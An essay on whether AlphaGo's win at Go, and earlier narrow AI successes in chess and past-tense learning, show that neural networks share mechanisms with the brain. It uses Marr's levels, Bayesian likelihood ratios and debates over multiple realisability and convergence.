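# Whether a narrow capability advance shows that a neural network works like the brain

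## The claim that a win at Go says something about the brain

In January 2016 Google DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion of the board game Go, by five games to none the previous October. No program had beaten a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap before. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that the feat had seemed at least a decade away.

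AlphaGo relied on artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are right often enough. Engineers loosely based the idea on nerve cells. So when a network makes a marked gain on one task, or on one family of closely related tasks (a *narrow capability advance*), some people infer that it has found something the brain also uses, and that general machine intelligence is therefore nearer than it looked.

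Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, drew a guarded version of that conclusion on Facebook on the day of the announcement. He wrote that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained before machines overtook humans, unlike robotic cars or Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo suggested to him that human neural intelligence "is not that complicated" and that current algorithms were touching "keystone, foundational aspects of it".

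Yudkowsky reasoned that Go is very hard for the techniques that had worked in chess, yet human masters learn it and play it largely by intuition. He attributed this to the cortex running an algorithm that generalises well, a premise about the brain that needs evidence of its own. He also noted that a single network design had already learned to play many old Atari video games. If deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, could now do something similar with Go, he thought the field might be getting into the range of methods that generalise as the cortex does. The size of the jump also mattered to him, and he had earlier said in private conversation that a sharply above-trend result at Go from a neural algorithm would be a warning sign.

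He did not claim that deep learning would be the final algorithm, and wrote only that the results "may indicate" a move into the range he described. He named a similar jump in machine programming as a possible next sign. An early commenter in the LessWrong discussion *How big a deal is this?* objected that the argument "proves too much", since chess and checkers programs would once have qualified as well.

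### How AlphaGo chose a move

In a game with fixed rules and no hidden information, a computer could in principle find the best move by checking every possible sequence of moves. A Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, sequences. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, puts this at more than 10^200 times the number for chess.

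Chess is also too large to search in full, so chess programs look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach. Deep Blue's scoring function combined more than 8,000 factors, many of them refinements of the beginner's rule that a rook is worth five pawns. Go has no such rule to start from. Strong players say that a position has "good shape", and Nielsen explains in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that decades of attempts had failed to turn that kind of judgement into a usable formula. DeepMind instead trained neural networks to learn it.

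The *policy network* takes in the board much as an image-recognition network takes in a picture, and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the move a strong human had played next. On positions not used in training, it picked the expert's move 57.0 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system. The team then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

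The *value network* takes in a position and returns one number, a prediction of who will win. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network played against itself.

During a match, a *tree search* puts these networks to work. The method, Monte Carlo tree search, was already standard in Go programs. The program grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one simulated line of play at a time. For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, it stores the policy network's probability *P*, the number of times *N* that simulations have tried the move, and the average score *Q* of the lines that passed through it. At each turn of a simulated line the program follows the move with the largest total of average score and bonus:

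$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big( Q(s_t,a) + u(s_t,a) \big), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The bonus *u* steers the search towards moves to which the policy network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries a move. A move with probability 0.4 that the search has already tried nine times has a bonus proportional to 0.4/10, or 0.04. An untried move with probability 0.1 has a bonus proportional to 0.1, so the search tries it next unless the first move has been scoring distinctly better.

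When a line reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the program scores that position twice. The value network gives its prediction, *v*, and a much faster and cruder policy plays the game out to the end, with result *z*. The program mixes the two:

$$V = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda z$$

Equal weights (λ = 0.5) worked best in DeepMind's tests. The program feeds the mixed score back into the averages of all the moves that led to the position, then starts another line. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

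Very little of this was new. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* found no genuinely new insight in the algorithms, and Dean, who lectures on AlphaGo at Cornell, describes it as "fairly standard pieces" joined at very large scale with careful engineering. If anything, this helps Yudkowsky, because he was making a claim about what current algorithms in general had begun to touch, and a trick that worked only for Go would have supported it less.

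### Two steps, either of which can fail

The inference has two steps. The first is from the capability to a *shared mechanism*, an algorithm or functional organisation that the network and the brain have in common at a stated level of detail. The second is from the shared mechanism to *general intelligence*, the ability to do well, or quickly learn to do well, across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

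Deep Blue shows that the inference from a win to the brain can fail even if we grant that any machine that judged positions as a human master does would soon be good at much else. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without judging positions that way. It searched an enormous number of positions and scored them with a function its engineers had written by hand, and the technology turned out, in Nielsen's words, to be "useful for chess and not much else".

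The Atari program shows the other failure. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built it with the brain in mind (*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, 2015). Its filters imitate cells in early visual cortex, which each respond to a small patch of the visual field. It learns from reward in a way that has a well-known parallel in the firing of dopamine neurons. It also stores past experience and trains on random samples of it, a process that may have a counterpart in the hippocampus. Even if all these likenesses are real, the program still struggled with games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to plan over long stretches.

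One detail also complicates Yudkowsky's use of this result. Mnih and colleagues applied one design, with one learning method and one set of settings, to 49 games, and on 29 of them it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score. But they trained a separate network on each game, so although the method was general across Atari games, each network had learned only one.

Nielsen made the same point about intuition in 2016. He argued that "intuition" covers many mental activities, and that success with some doesn't guarantee success with the rest. AlphaGo's success therefore doesn't show that computers, which could already do logic, now have little left to achieve. This holds even if a network's feel for a Go position works exactly as a master's does.

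A person can also forecast general intelligence from a win at Go without claiming that the program works like the brain. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game was one that commentators thought no human would have chosen. Ten years later Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’*, reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, traced the innovations he sees as now paving the way to artificial general intelligence back to that move. He was impressed that the program had gone beyond imitating human experts. Such an argument does not rely on neuroscience, so refuting the claim about the brain would not weaken it.

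### What "similar architecture" can mean

People often argue from a win at Go to a claim about the brain by saying that the network and the brain have a similar architecture. That can mean several things, and AlphaGo's win is much more relevant to some of them than to others. To distinguish them, it helps to use the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), held that any information-processing system can be studied. Boza's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* reproduces the guiding questions for each level. The computational level concerns the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents its input and output, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational level concerns how the system physically carries this out.

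Marr's own example was an adding machine. The computational level covers both what the machine does, which is add numbers, and why addition suits its task. In a shop, for example, the total should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* that whether the machine uses Arabic, Roman or binary numerals is a matter for the algorithmic level. Two tills that agree on every bill may therefore differ completely inside. Philosophers call this possibility of producing the same behaviour by different mechanisms *multiple realisability*. But separately formed systems sometimes arrive at the same solution because the task favours it, which is called *convergence*. An observer cannot tell from a record of wins alone which of the two has occurred.

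Still, the fact that brains consist of cells and AlphaGo ran on chips is not a reason to dismiss the comparison. Bechtel and Shagrir give the example of two elements that inhibit each other. Under a broad range of conditions, they form a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input drops well below that level. This behavior is explained by how the elements are arranged, and many kinds of parts can serve as the elements. A network and a brain could share an algorithm in the same way.

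To an engineer, "architecture" usually means the *network design* fixed before training, such as the layers, the connections and any added search procedure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to apply Marr's levels to the Atari program, in which the network's architecture falls under implementation. An *algorithm* is the series of steps a trained network or a person takes to get from a task's input to the answer. Engineers do not write these steps into a network. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, stress that language models acquire their algorithms in training. The networks in AlphaGo also acquired theirs this way.

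A result from Silver and colleagues shows that a network's design does not determine the algorithm it learns. When they trained the value network on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, it memorised the results and did badly on new games. When they trained the same design on positions from 30 million separate games, it predicted results for new positions nearly as well as for positions it had trained on.

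Psychologists and neuroscientists tend to mean functional organisation or cognitive architecture instead. *Functional organisation* is which parts of a brain or a trained network do which work, and how they interact. A *cognitive architecture* is the lasting set of mechanisms, and the links between them, that a mind uses across many tasks.

AlphaGo's 5–0 win added little evidence that its network design resembles the brain's. DeepMind had adapted the layers from image recognition, so any resemblance to visual cortex existed before the first game. The score also could not reveal much about functional organisation. The engineers chose to divide the work into proposing moves, scoring positions and looking ahead, and the result of a game does not show how work is divided inside each network. The win also revealed little about cognitive architecture, because AlphaGo had only one task.

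AlphaGo's algorithm gives the win some relevance to the brain. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, because it chose them better and judged them more precisely, and they call this "perhaps closer to how humans play". The "perhaps" is warranted, because the comparison is with Deep Blue, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Better evidence for Yudkowsky is a result he quoted in the same post, that the networks without any search played as well as programs simulating thousands of games. One pass through a network is at least the right sort of thing to compare with a master's glance at the board.

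The policy network's agreement with human moves is weak evidence that it shares an algorithm with the brain, since DeepMind trained it to produce that agreement. The complete program could also play very differently from people. According to Dean, the network trained on human games put the chance of a person playing the program's move 37 at about 1 in 10,000.

Yudkowsky's phrase about a cortical algorithm that generalises refers instead to the procedure by which a system learns. General-purpose learning methods had produced a judgement of Go positions that programmers had been unable to write down, which showed that this judgement can be learned from examples and practice. It does not follow that people learn it in the same way, and one difference was plain at the time. AlphaGo started from about 150,000 human games, whereas people, as Nielsen observed, learn a great deal from far fewer.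 Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, later learned only from games against itself.

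## When a success counts as evidence of a shared mechanism

Neuroscientists also draw conclusions about how the brain works from what a network can do. In cognitive computational neuroscience, which builds computer models to explain how nervous systems produce behaviour, researchers train a network on a task and then compare its outputs with human behaviour, or its internal activity with brain recordings. If the two match, they often write as though the network works the way the brain does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, translated such statements from published papers into formal logic to check whether the conclusions follow.

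### A conditional that points the wrong way

The argument Guest and Martin found looks like *modus ponens*, the valid form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". If a model matches human behaviour or brain data, it does what humans do; this model matches; therefore it does what humans do. The first premise is weak, and they doubt that anyone explicitly believes it about something as complex as a brain. They ask the reader to picture two clocks with identical faces, one driven by gears and the other by a chip. Both tell the time equally well, but nobody could learn how the gears fit together by opening the clock with the chip.

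Researchers can defend the reverse of the premise, that if a model does what humans do, it will match the human data. But a match doesn't then prove that the model does what humans do. Inferring that it does is the mistake logicians call *affirming the consequent*. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained, because a cleaning lorry may have just gone by. Similarly, even if any program that judged Go positions as a master does would play strongly, AlphaGo's strong play doesn't prove that it judged positions that way.

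Guest and Martin also noticed that researchers treat failures differently from successes. Anyone who accepts "if P then Q" must also accept that if Q is false, so is P (*modus tollens*). An engineer can make a network label an obvious panda a gibbon by changing the photograph in ways people cannot see. If matching people on ordinary photographs guaranteed seeing as people see, this mistake would mean that the network had never matched them on ordinary photographs. It had, so there is no such guarantee. Researchers seldom reason this way. They tend to say that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism, or they look for something human in the mistake.

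### What a match does to the odds

Scientists can reply that their inference is probabilistic rather than deductive. A wet street makes it more likely that it rained, even though it doesn't prove it. Guest and Martin partly address this reply. They say that they don't advocate using deductive rules on inductive problems, and they accept that a careful "may" can make the argument probabilistic. They add that probabilistic inference is subject to the same constraints, since it also needs a true premise about how models relate to brains.

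They are right that it needs such a premise, and probability theory specifies which one. Write *S* for the hypothesis that the network and the brain share a mechanism, and *E* for the network's success. Bayes's rule then gives the odds on *S* after the success:

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\text{not }S\mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)} \times \frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \text{not }S)}$$

The last fraction, the *likelihood ratio*, is the probability of the success if the mechanism is shared, divided by the probability of the success if it is not.

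The figures in this example are illustrative and are not estimates about AlphaGo. Before a network succeeds at a task, someone gives a probability of 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9, to the hypothesis that it shares a mechanism with the brain. The network would succeed with probability 0.6 if it shares the mechanism and 0.3 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the success raises the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 0.18. The hypothesis is nearly twice as probable as before, but it is still probably false.

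Now suppose the same person runs a follow-up test, for example of whether the network makes the same odd mistakes as people. A network with the shared mechanism passes with probability 0.7, and one without it passes with probability 0.07. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the odds of a shared mechanism to 20 to 9, or a probability of 0.69. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.93, or about 0.32, and lowers the probability to 0.07, which is less than it was before any results came in.

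The error test is much more informative than the success, almost entirely because a network unlike the brain so rarely passes it. A brain-like network does similarly well on both (0.7 against 0.6). The table shows how the results change when one assumption is varied and the others are held fixed.

| Assumption changed | After the success | After also passing the error test | After failing the error test |
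|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Prior probability 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Prior probability 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Unlike networks succeed with probability 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Unlike networks succeed with probability 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Unlike networks pass the error test with probability 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Two people who see the same network pass both tests can therefore reach estimates anywhere from 0.17 to 0.95 without either making an arithmetic mistake.

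The calculation also assumes that the tests are conditionally independent. Among networks with the shared mechanism, those that succeed at the task must be just as likely to pass the error test as those that fail, and the same must hold among networks without it. This assumption is easy to violate. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's policy network to predict human moves, so it would tend to agree with people on other measures of move choice too, even if it worked differently inside. If half of the networks that succeed at the task without the shared mechanism also pass the error test, the ratio for a pass drops from 10 to 1.4, and the final probability is 0.24 instead of 0.69.

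The lopsided treatment of failures that Guest and Martin describe is inconsistent with Bayes's rule, because if success raises the probability of a shared mechanism, failure must lower it. In the example, failing at the original task would have lowered the probability from 0.10 to 0.06. How far it should fall depends on how often a network that shares the mechanism would fail anyway, and in some cases that rate is high.

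Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use *auxiliary oversight* to mean the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. One of their examples is a test on sentences with nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than language models on this test. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Their earlier failure was weak evidence that they lacked the ability, because a model with the ability could easily have failed under those conditions. Lampinen tested whether the conditions explained the failure, whereas a researcher who only says that a network needs more training does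 not.

The remaining dispute is over the probability that a network succeeds without sharing the brain's mechanism. Yudkowsky, in effect, judged it to be low for Go because the techniques that had worked in chess did so badly there. The commenter who replied that chess would once have qualified too was questioning that estimate. Multiple realisability is a reason to think the probability is high, although convergence favours a lower one.

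### Many mechanisms for one behaviour

The two clocks illustrate something slightly different from what philosophers usually mean by multiple realisability. McGrath and Russin's *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* defines it as the claim that the same mental states and processes can occur in a range of physical systems. The paper compares this to chess, which people can play on a board, with coconuts in the sand, or on a computer. The rules stay the same and only the material varies. Multiple realisability in this sense helps the case for a shared mechanism, because it allows a network on a chip to run the same algorithm as a cortex. The clocks, by contrast, perform the same function in different ways, and only this kind of variation allows a network to succeed without resembling the brain.

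Whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on how much detail the comparison includes. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) write in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that language models have the same sort of implications for human language as aeroplanes have for how birds fly. They mean this dismissively, but an aeroplane and a gull both get lift from air moving over a wing, even though only the gull flaps its wings.

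Philosophers of neuroscience have argued over how closely a model must resemble a mechanism to explain it. As *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) recounts, Craver and Kaplan proposed in 2011 that a model explains something only if it maps onto the underlying mechanism. Cao and Yamins later revised this requirement to explicitly allow abstraction, because it seemed to demand too direct a correspondence between parts. Their revision is reasonable, but a network and a brain can more easily share a description when it is more abstract, so we can infer less from the match about what else the network will be able to do.

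Multiple realisability can also be overstated. The possibility of an unlike mechanism defeats the deductive argument, but it doesn't set the probability at 0.3 or any other figure, because that depends on how common unlike mechanisms are among systems that succeed. And although multiple realisability limits what anyone can learn from a system's record of wins, examining the system's insides may still be informative. McGrath and Russin imagine someone working out the rules of chess by watching people play. The front-row pieces all have the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they all move alike, even though a chess set made of coconuts would not provide that clue.

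### Whether hard tasks leave few solutions

Cao and Yamins argue for convergence with what they call the *contravariance principle*. As Yamins and Nayebi (2026) summarise it in *Contravariance Theory*, the harder the task, the fewer the solutions for a network of a given size, and so the more likely it is that any two solutions resemble each other in important respects. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs of real scenes into a thousand categories of object. Since primates also recognise objects in real scenes, a network that can sort these photographs is more likely to resemble a primate's visual system.

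Yamins and Nayebi offer this principle to explain results on *brain predictivity*, which is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same inputs. If the principle holds for a task, a network that works unlike the brain seldom succeeds at it, so success is strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every system that solves the first can also solve the second. The harder task therefore has no more solutions than the easier one, a principle they acknowledge is a tautology. But the definition only ranks tasks related in this way. Go is not harder than chess in this sense, because AlphaGo could not play chess. A smaller set of solutions can also contain very different ones. If a hundred mechanisms can do an easy task and two can do a harder one, those two may differ as much as any pair in the hundred.

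Yamins and Nayebi have since turned the informal idea into theorems. They consider layered networks in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a *nonlinearity*, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Two networks are *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map (with a constant shift) turns one network's activity into the other's. They are *strongly aligned* if their individual units match one to one, apart from rescaling. Weak alignment seems a much looser standard, because a linear map can mix all the units together.

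Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers. It says that a minimum share of the units in the earlier layer must then match individually:

$$\text{share of matching units} \ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

Here *d* is the number of units in the layer, and *m* measures the task's difficulty as the smallest number of units whose nonlinearity any successful network of that general design must use at that layer. The reasoning is that a nonlinearity leaves a kink in the response where a unit switches on, and a linear map cannot remove a kink. If the kinks of two networks lay along different directions, the networks would no longer be weakly aligned one layer later.

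If a task requires at least 80 units, the theorem guarantees that 80 per cent of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 8 per cent in a layer of 1,000. The task is equally hard in both cases, but the larger network can solve it in more ways.

Another theorem drops the assumption that the networks are aligned at successive layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, strong alignment spreads backwards through the earlier ones, except at weight settings so rare that a random choice would almost surely miss them. The networks have to be *minimal*, which roughly means that no layer contains redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is likely to be inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave it to future work to find out whether real brains and networks are minimal, and whether learning avoids the exceptional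 settings.

These conditions are substantial, and nobody has shown that AlphaGo's networks or a Go master's brain meet them. The theorem also assumes that the two systems' final layers already agree, but AlphaGo sometimes chose moves that a person would almost never play.

Another objection, from Elber-Dorozko's *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, is that training a network on a task is likely to reveal how the brain does it only if the brain has a subsystem dedicated to that task, most likely because evolution or development produced one. Similarly, a scientist who finds a light bulb and notices that it gives off heat might try to explain the heat by building a radiator. The radiator heats just as well and, like the bulb, warms up when connected to electricity, but she would still have missed that the bulb produces heat as a by-product of making light.

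Elber-Dorozko applies this to chess. People play chess with brain mechanisms that evolved for other purposes, so it would be astonishing if they computed as a purpose-built chess program does. A champion might conceivably develop a dedicated mechanism through practice, but Elber-Dorozko finds that this fits poorly with what researchers know about how chess skill changes the brain.

The objection also applies to Go, and it is strong against the idea that AlphaGo and a master share an algorithm for judging positions. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's version. He suspected that networks and cortex learn by a similar general procedure, and brains plausibly did evolve to learn. But for his claim, the relevant hard task is learning many different things, and one success at Go is a small sample of that.

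### When a harder task only needs more data

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, defend a much looser likeness between brains and networks. On their account, both learn by *direct fit*, adjusting an enormous number of parameters until their responses suit the examples they have met, without working out the underlying rules. A cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable synapses, so by the usual standards of statistics a brain has far too many parameters. This is in tension with the minimality in the theorems above. Minimality concerns redundant units, not the number of connections, so there is no strict contradiction, but a system with so much spare capacity has plenty of room for redundancy.

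In a small experiment to show what direct fit can and cannot do, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine wave, with *x* between −5 and 5. They tested it on new points with *x* between −15 and 15. The network predicted new points as well as the true formula did within the training range, but poorly outside it. It had learned to *interpolate*, or fill in between known examples, but could not *extrapolate* beyond them.

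They then made the problem harder in one respect by extending the sine wave on both sides with an arbitrary curve that no simple formula describes. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the same network fitted this curve too. The new task covered three times the range and had no overall rule to discover, but the same method worked with more data. If they had instead asked the network to predict the original sine wave correctly far outside the training range, more points from the middle would not have helped, and the network would have needed something closer to the rule.

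Arithmetic shows the same difference. A program can add any two numbers below 1,000 by looking up the answer in a table with a million entries. For numbers below a million, the table needs a trillion entries. An engineer with unlimited memory can keep enlarging the table, so longer numbers do not require a different algorithm. If memory cannot grow, the table soon becomes too large, and only methods that work for numbers of any length remain possible. There is still more than one of these, since a program can add the digits from right to left and carry, as children learn to, or convert both numbers to binary, add them and convert back.

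So a harder task narrows the possible algorithms when the simpler ones cannot meet the new demand just by growing. For learning systems, an important limit is the amount of data. Kodner and colleagues draw on learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from examples, to argue that a learner with little data and reasonable computation can consider only a restricted set of patterns. They estimate that a child receives no more than about ten million words or word fragments a year. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3, released in 2020, on 300 billion, which a child would need at least 30,000 years to receive. With that much data, a network can learn in ways that a child cannot, so its fluency is weaker evidence of a shared way of learning than it would be if the network had learned from a child's input.

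Making a task harder may even make a network's solution less like the human one. The face-recognition network FaceNet learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people, whereas a person knows roughly 5,000 faces. Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would behave more like a person if its training covered only 5,000 people and a few million images. If the prediction is right, learning to tell 8 million people apart, a harder task than the one people face, made the network less like us.

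Programs that relied on a hand-written scoring formula had failed at Go, so any program that won had to judge positions well. But the match put no limit on training, and DeepMind trained its program on tens of millions of positions and ran it on more than a thousand processors during play. That made it easier for a program to win without learning or playing as people do, which is a reason to put the disputed probability well above the 0.06 in the table.

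The likeness that Hasson and colleagues propose doesn't change this. They argue that brains and networks share the general strategy of fitting by brute force, but can differ considerably in circuitry, learning rules and goals. Guest and Martin think it remains to be seen whether they share even that strategy. If they do, that was already true before AlphaGo played a game and would still be true if AlphaGo had lost.

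### Unlike mechanisms and general intelligence

Showing that a successful network works quite differently from a brain would not by itself show that its success is superficial or that general intelligence is no nearer. Millière and Rathkopf use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that any substantive difference from the human way of doing something shows that a network's solution lacks generality. They class it, along with auxiliary oversight, as a form of anthropocentric bias, which means holding machines to human standards without good reason.

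Their example is again addition. A network that has memorised a table of sums can't add, because it has no answer for a sum that isn't in the table. A network that has learned a general procedure can add, even if no person has ever used that procedure, and it might well add better than people do. Whether a network can add depends on how it handles new sums, not on whether it works like a human. Conversely, a network could share a mechanism with the visual cortex and be able to do nothing except recognise objects.

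People who compare networks with humans can also overestimate the humans. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word *anthropofabulation* for judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a network before crediting it with human-like competence, while ignoring the mistakes people make.

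Millière and Rathkopf accept likeness to human thought as a place to start looking, but not as a requirement for thinking with language, even though humans are the only undisputed example. They argue that whether a system has an ability is an empirical question, and that building the human mechanism into the definition would settle the answer in advance.

A mechanism unlike the brain's can still be a handicap if it needs too many examples to learn. General intelligence includes learning unfamiliar tasks quickly, and a system that needs thousands of lifetimes of examples for each new skill falls short of that, however well it performs afterwards. But researchers can measure how many examples a system needs to learn a new task without knowing whether it learns as a brain does.

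## What earlier narrow successes were taken to show

Researchers had been drawing conclusions about minds from board games for decades before AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo*, Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the win over Fan Hui and presented it as the latest in a series of computer successes at noughts and crosses (1952), checkers (1994), chess (1997), the quiz show *Jeopardy!* (2011) and the Atari games. They called games a testing ground for algorithms that tackle problems "in ways similar to humans". The program that won at chess did not work in ways similar to humans, although the founders of computer chess had hoped that such a program would.

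### Chess

The mathematician Claude Shannon published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950. Because people generally believe that chess requires thinking, he reasoned that a machine that played it well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, recounts that Shannon described Type A programs, which search by brute force to a limited depth, and Type B programs, which use rules of thumb to follow only the promising lines, as masters do. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A to be slow and weak.

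Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon also wanted a chess program to play as humans do. In 1958 they argued that such a program was worth building as a deliberate attempt to simulate human thought, so it had to make good moves for the right reasons. Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess program would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". He also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years.

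It took nearly forty years, and Type A won. Its central procedure, *minimax*, builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and works backwards, assuming that the program will choose the highest score on its turns and the opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth +5 and −3 to the program, and another allows replies worth +1 and 0. The first move is rated −3 and the second 0, so the program plays the second. Only the scoring requires knowledge of chess, and a faster computer can search a bigger tree, so programs improved with each generation of hardware without anyone having to learn more about how people play. After a minimax program won a computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B.

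Psychologists found that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns, whereas Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. John McCarthy, a founder of AI who had built chess programs, complained in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies. He wrote that this would have produced some science, but mainly very fast flies.

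In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. In terms of the likelihood ratio, he put the probability of unbeatable chess without general intelligence close to zero. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recalled the passage when Deep Blue was in the news and judged that events had thoroughly disproved it. By 1996 Hofstadter had concluded that a machine could play chess without deep thinking.

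Deep Blue's win did not refute Simon's inference. He and his colleagues had required that the program play for human reasons, and Deep Blue never met that condition. We therefore still don't know whether a Type B champion would have taught anyone anything about thought. The history does show that people who compete to win will use whatever method wins most easily, and in chess that method was unlike the human one.

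### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an early critic of the chess programs. AI researchers responded by arranging a match between him and a program called MacHack, and he lost. Ensmenger points out that the defeat was irrelevant to Dreyfus's argument, since he had never claimed to play well.

Dreyfus later called the mistake he thought AI researchers kept making the *first-step fallacy*, a name he credited to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s. The fallacy is to treat an early success as a step along a continuous path, so that reaching the goal requires only more of the same. Bar-Hillel thought that people who had got a machine to do something badly tended to believe they had done most of the work, when getting it to do the thing well might be much harder. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus repeated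 his brother Stuart's remark that the fallacy was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's first fallacy in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence.

But every technology that eventually worked also had a first step, so calling an advance a first step doesn't show that it will lead no further. The monkey can't reach the moon by climbing because trees are short. Minimax had no such obvious limit and kept improving for decades, but the gains were in chess. A better sign that a method will lead further is that it starts to succeed, without much new engineering, at tasks nobody designed it for.

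Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach, because a program would need to know about the world to see that in "The box was in the pen" the pen is a playpen. Language models now routinely deal with ambiguities of this kind, an ability they acquired from training on large amounts of text. The method's breadth was clear early. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, noted in a comment on Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017) that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 used a simple, standard design and handled many kinds of task without further training on any of them. GPT-3 was also substantially better than GPT-2, mainly because it was bigger.

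### A network that made children's mistakes

In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small neural network that learned to turn English verbs into the past tense. They had evidence that it made the same mistakes as people, which nobody thought was true of Deep Blue. Children often say "went" correctly at first, then start saying "goed", and later return to "went". Psychologists had explained "goed" by saying that the child had discovered the rule "add *-ed*" and was applying it too widely.

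Rumelhart and McClelland's network had no built-in rule for forming the past tense. One layer of adjustable connections linked units that coded the sounds of a verb's stem to units that coded the sounds of its past tense. They trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then on 420. It got the irregular verbs right, then began adding *-ed* to them, and then got them right again. They concluded that a rule might only describe what children do, with nothing in their heads that corresponds to it.

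Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988. They pointed out that the network started making errors just when its trainers switched it from ten mostly irregular verbs to hundreds of mostly regular ones, and that children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly at that stage. The network also failed on about a third of the 72 regular verbs it had not been trained on, producing "membled" as the past tense of "mail". And because it received only sounds, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

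Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed in 2018 that a modern network learns the past tense almost perfectly and handles nearly all new regular verbs. They also reported that it rated invented verbs much as people do. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater tested this claim in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) and found that the agreement with people varied from one training run to the next. Even the pooled results fitted people worse than an older rule-based model did. Better engineering thus enabled networks to do what Pinker and Prince had found they could not, but it did not settle whether they form past tenses as people do.

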